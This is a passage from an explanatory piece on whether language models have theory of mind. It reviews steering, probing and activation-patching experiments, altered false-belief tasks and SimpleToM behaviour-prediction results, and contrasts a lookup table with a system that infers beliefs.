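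Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek 7B, in the direction that indicated "she believes it, but it is false". The table shows how often each model correctly identified the main character's belief. The last column counts only scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly.

| | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
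| Mistral, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart, and a random push had almost no effect. DeepSeek's result is less convincing. It got more false beliefs right but more true beliefs wrong, so its score on both versions hardly changed. The push may only have made it more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

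*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar evidence in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video. Probes could read the main character's belief from many of its attention heads. These studies show where a network holds information about beliefs, but not how it arrives at that information.

### How a network retrieves a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out a possible mechanism and tested its predictions. Their stories have two characters who each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". The researchers proposed that the network does this in four steps:

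1. It labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, so that Carla is the second character and coffee the second drink.
2. At each drink, it stores the labels of the character and container that belong with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their labels to find the matching drink, and retrieves the label "second drink".
4. It looks back at the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

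To test this, they took a story with the opposite order and new drinks. Carla fills her cup with tea first, so the correct answer is the first drink. They copied the activity at the end of the new prompt into the same position in the original prompt. If the activity contained a drink's name, the answer to the original question should change to "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the answer should be "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

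In Llama 3 70B, copying the activity from any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying it from layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The network therefore seems to determine which drink to name, then retrieve the word a few layers later, as the researchers had predicted. A collection of memorised answers seems unlikely to produce "beer" here.

When a story states that Bob can see Carla's actions, the network appears to add another label, which lets it include her actions in Bob's beliefs. This step is the closest to theory of mind. The rest of the mechanism could equally be used to remember which key opens which door. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B did not keep a running record of what boxes contained, but put the information together after the question. A network may likewise work out characters'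 beliefs when a question requires them.

Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories on which the model had answered correctly, so their experiments explain only its successes. They also told the model directly who could see whom, which people in everyday life usually have to infer from walls, distances and the direction someone is facing.

### Altered stories

A model might also pass a false-belief test because the test is well known and appeared in its training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on such tests, but that GPT-4's training data probably included many of them. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to tests that models had passed. The models failed the altered tests, even though the changes respected the principles of theory of mind.

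One alteration makes the container transparent. Someone who reads "biscuits" on a tin of buttons will expect biscuits, but if the buttons are in a glass jar with the same label, they will see the buttons. A model that still answers "biscuits" has followed the familiar story instead of working out what the person can see.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed such stories a little at a time to find out why models fail. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. The error would then be partly about a physical property, transparency. But theory of mind depends on such properties because they affect what people can see and therefore believe, so a model that ignores them will misjudge people too.

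Newer models do much better on the classic task. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and 0% to the one that actually held it. GPT-4o's answers were erratic. GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge, people's tendency to let what they know influence their estimate of what someone else believes. Its answers are ideal for identifying the character's belief, but a researcher who used it to simulate people taking this test would miss a typical human error.

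GPT-5 also did well in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), which tested whether models could plan and act to create beliefs in others instead of identifying them. On the false-belief tasks, the paper's statistics imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. A strong result for one model therefore doesn't carry over to others of the same period. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that simple changes can still make them fail.

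### Naming a belief and predicting what follows

To predict behaviour, a model has to identify a person's belief and then use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories that language models wrote and human annotators checked. In one, a can of crisps has mould in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows results from the paper's updated version.

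| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always recognised that Mary couldn't know about the mould, yet many of them predicted her behaviour as if she did. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far below chance, so it must have consistently judged people by facts they didn't know, which looks like an extreme curse of knowledge. GPT-5 made the same mistake fairly often, although it showed no such bias on the classic task. GPT-5, released in 2025, was the newest model tested, so today's best models may do better.

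Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control. Its reasoning was that he would put safety first, and it didn't mention that he couldn't see the snake.

Reminding the models of their own answer to the first question helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgment. The models gave the information when asked but often didn't use it when predicting what someone would do, which is the behavioural counterpart of the problem with probes.

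Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether models are unable to make this connection or are able to but don't. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on behaviour questions from 28.9% to 63.2%, which suggests that the model had the ability but wasn't using it. Adding a solved question from a similar story to the prompt raised accuracy on behaviour questions to 66.0%, but lowered it on judgment questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. The example may have taught the model a way of answering that suited only one of the two question types.

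A reminder improves predictions partly by indicating which fact matters. In a conversation with a real user, nobody points out that the user hasn't seen the email the assistant is discussing. An assistant that needs the hint will make poor predictions when people have different information. Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models. Their baseline for Llama was about ten points below the one Gu and colleagues found, so the exact size of the gap depends on how researchers ask the question.

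### A table of answers and a system that infers

These results bear on the old question of whether a system can predict people without understanding them. Two systems could correctly answer the same questions about a thousand stories in different ways. One could look up each story in a table of stored answers, using the answer for the most similar story if there is no match. The other could work out what each person believes and wants, then predict what they will do.

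One of the thousand stories is about Aisha, who leaves her cake in the office fridge and goes to a meeting. Tom moves it to a cupboard. Both systems predict that Aisha will look in the fridge. Testing the two systems on new versions of the story would distinguish them.

| Change to the story | Table of stored answers | System that infers |
|---|---|---|
| The fridge has a glass door | Fridge | She will see that the cake is gone and look elsewhere |
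| Tom texts her that he moved it | Fridge | Cupboard |
| Tom texts her, but she thinks he is joking | Fridge | Fridge |
| She now wants to avoid cake | Fridge | She will stay away from the fridge, and may find the cake while getting a cup |

Both systems give the same answer after the third change, so it is useful only together with the second. The fourth change tests desires, which false-belief tasks usually hold constant. A larger table would help the first system, but it would have to be enormous. If 20 facts in a story could each be true or false, the story would have about a million (2²⁰) versions.

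If the table contained every possible story, no question could distinguish the two systems, and we would have to look inside them. Changing one entry in the table would change one answer, while changing the other system's record of where Aisha thinks the cake is would change every prediction that depends on it, including where she looks, whether she is surprised and whether she suspects Tom. This is a reasonable test of understanding in a limited sense, and it doesn't require deciding whether the system is conscious.

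A sceptic would say that language models are closer to the table. They were trained on text that contains the tests, they make mistakes when the container in a test is transparent, and their answers about what Mary knows go wrong when the question changes. Zhu and colleagues mention the comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Critics of Centaur similarly suspected that it predicted choices without using the instructions. On this view, a probe that finds Noor's belief in a network has found a useful by-product of processing sentences about seeing.

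A defender of the view that models have a theory of mind would cite the beer answer as evidence. A table of stored answers would not be expected to return a drink that is wrong in both stories, but a system that looks up "the first drink" could. The defender could add that people also fall for the curse of knowledge, and nobody concludes from this that they have no theory of mind. Failures on glass jars show that a model's inferences are incomplete, not that it makes none.

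The defender has the better case on simple stories about who saw what, at least for the models whose activity researchers have examined. The sceptic has the better case on everyday prediction, where a model has to recognise without a hint that someone's belief matters. Researchers have also studied wants much less than beliefs. In the social prediction experiments, the best models predicted players' choices well but didn't carry a player's motives over to a new game, which a system that had inferred those motives should do.

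Interventions could show whether predictions about behaviour use the same representation as answers about beliefs. Zhu and colleagues used belief questions to find a direction, then steered Mistral along it while the model predicted what characters would do. Its accuracy for characters with false beliefs rose from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a random direction. The two tasks therefore seem to share some of their representation, but the model still got most of these predictions wrong. Repeating the test on Mary and the mouldy crisps would be more informative. If steering a model towards "she doesn't know" made it predict that she will pay, that would show the model can already use the belief but doesn't do so without steering. If steering changed its answer about what she knows but not its prediction, the prediction would have to depend on a different representation.
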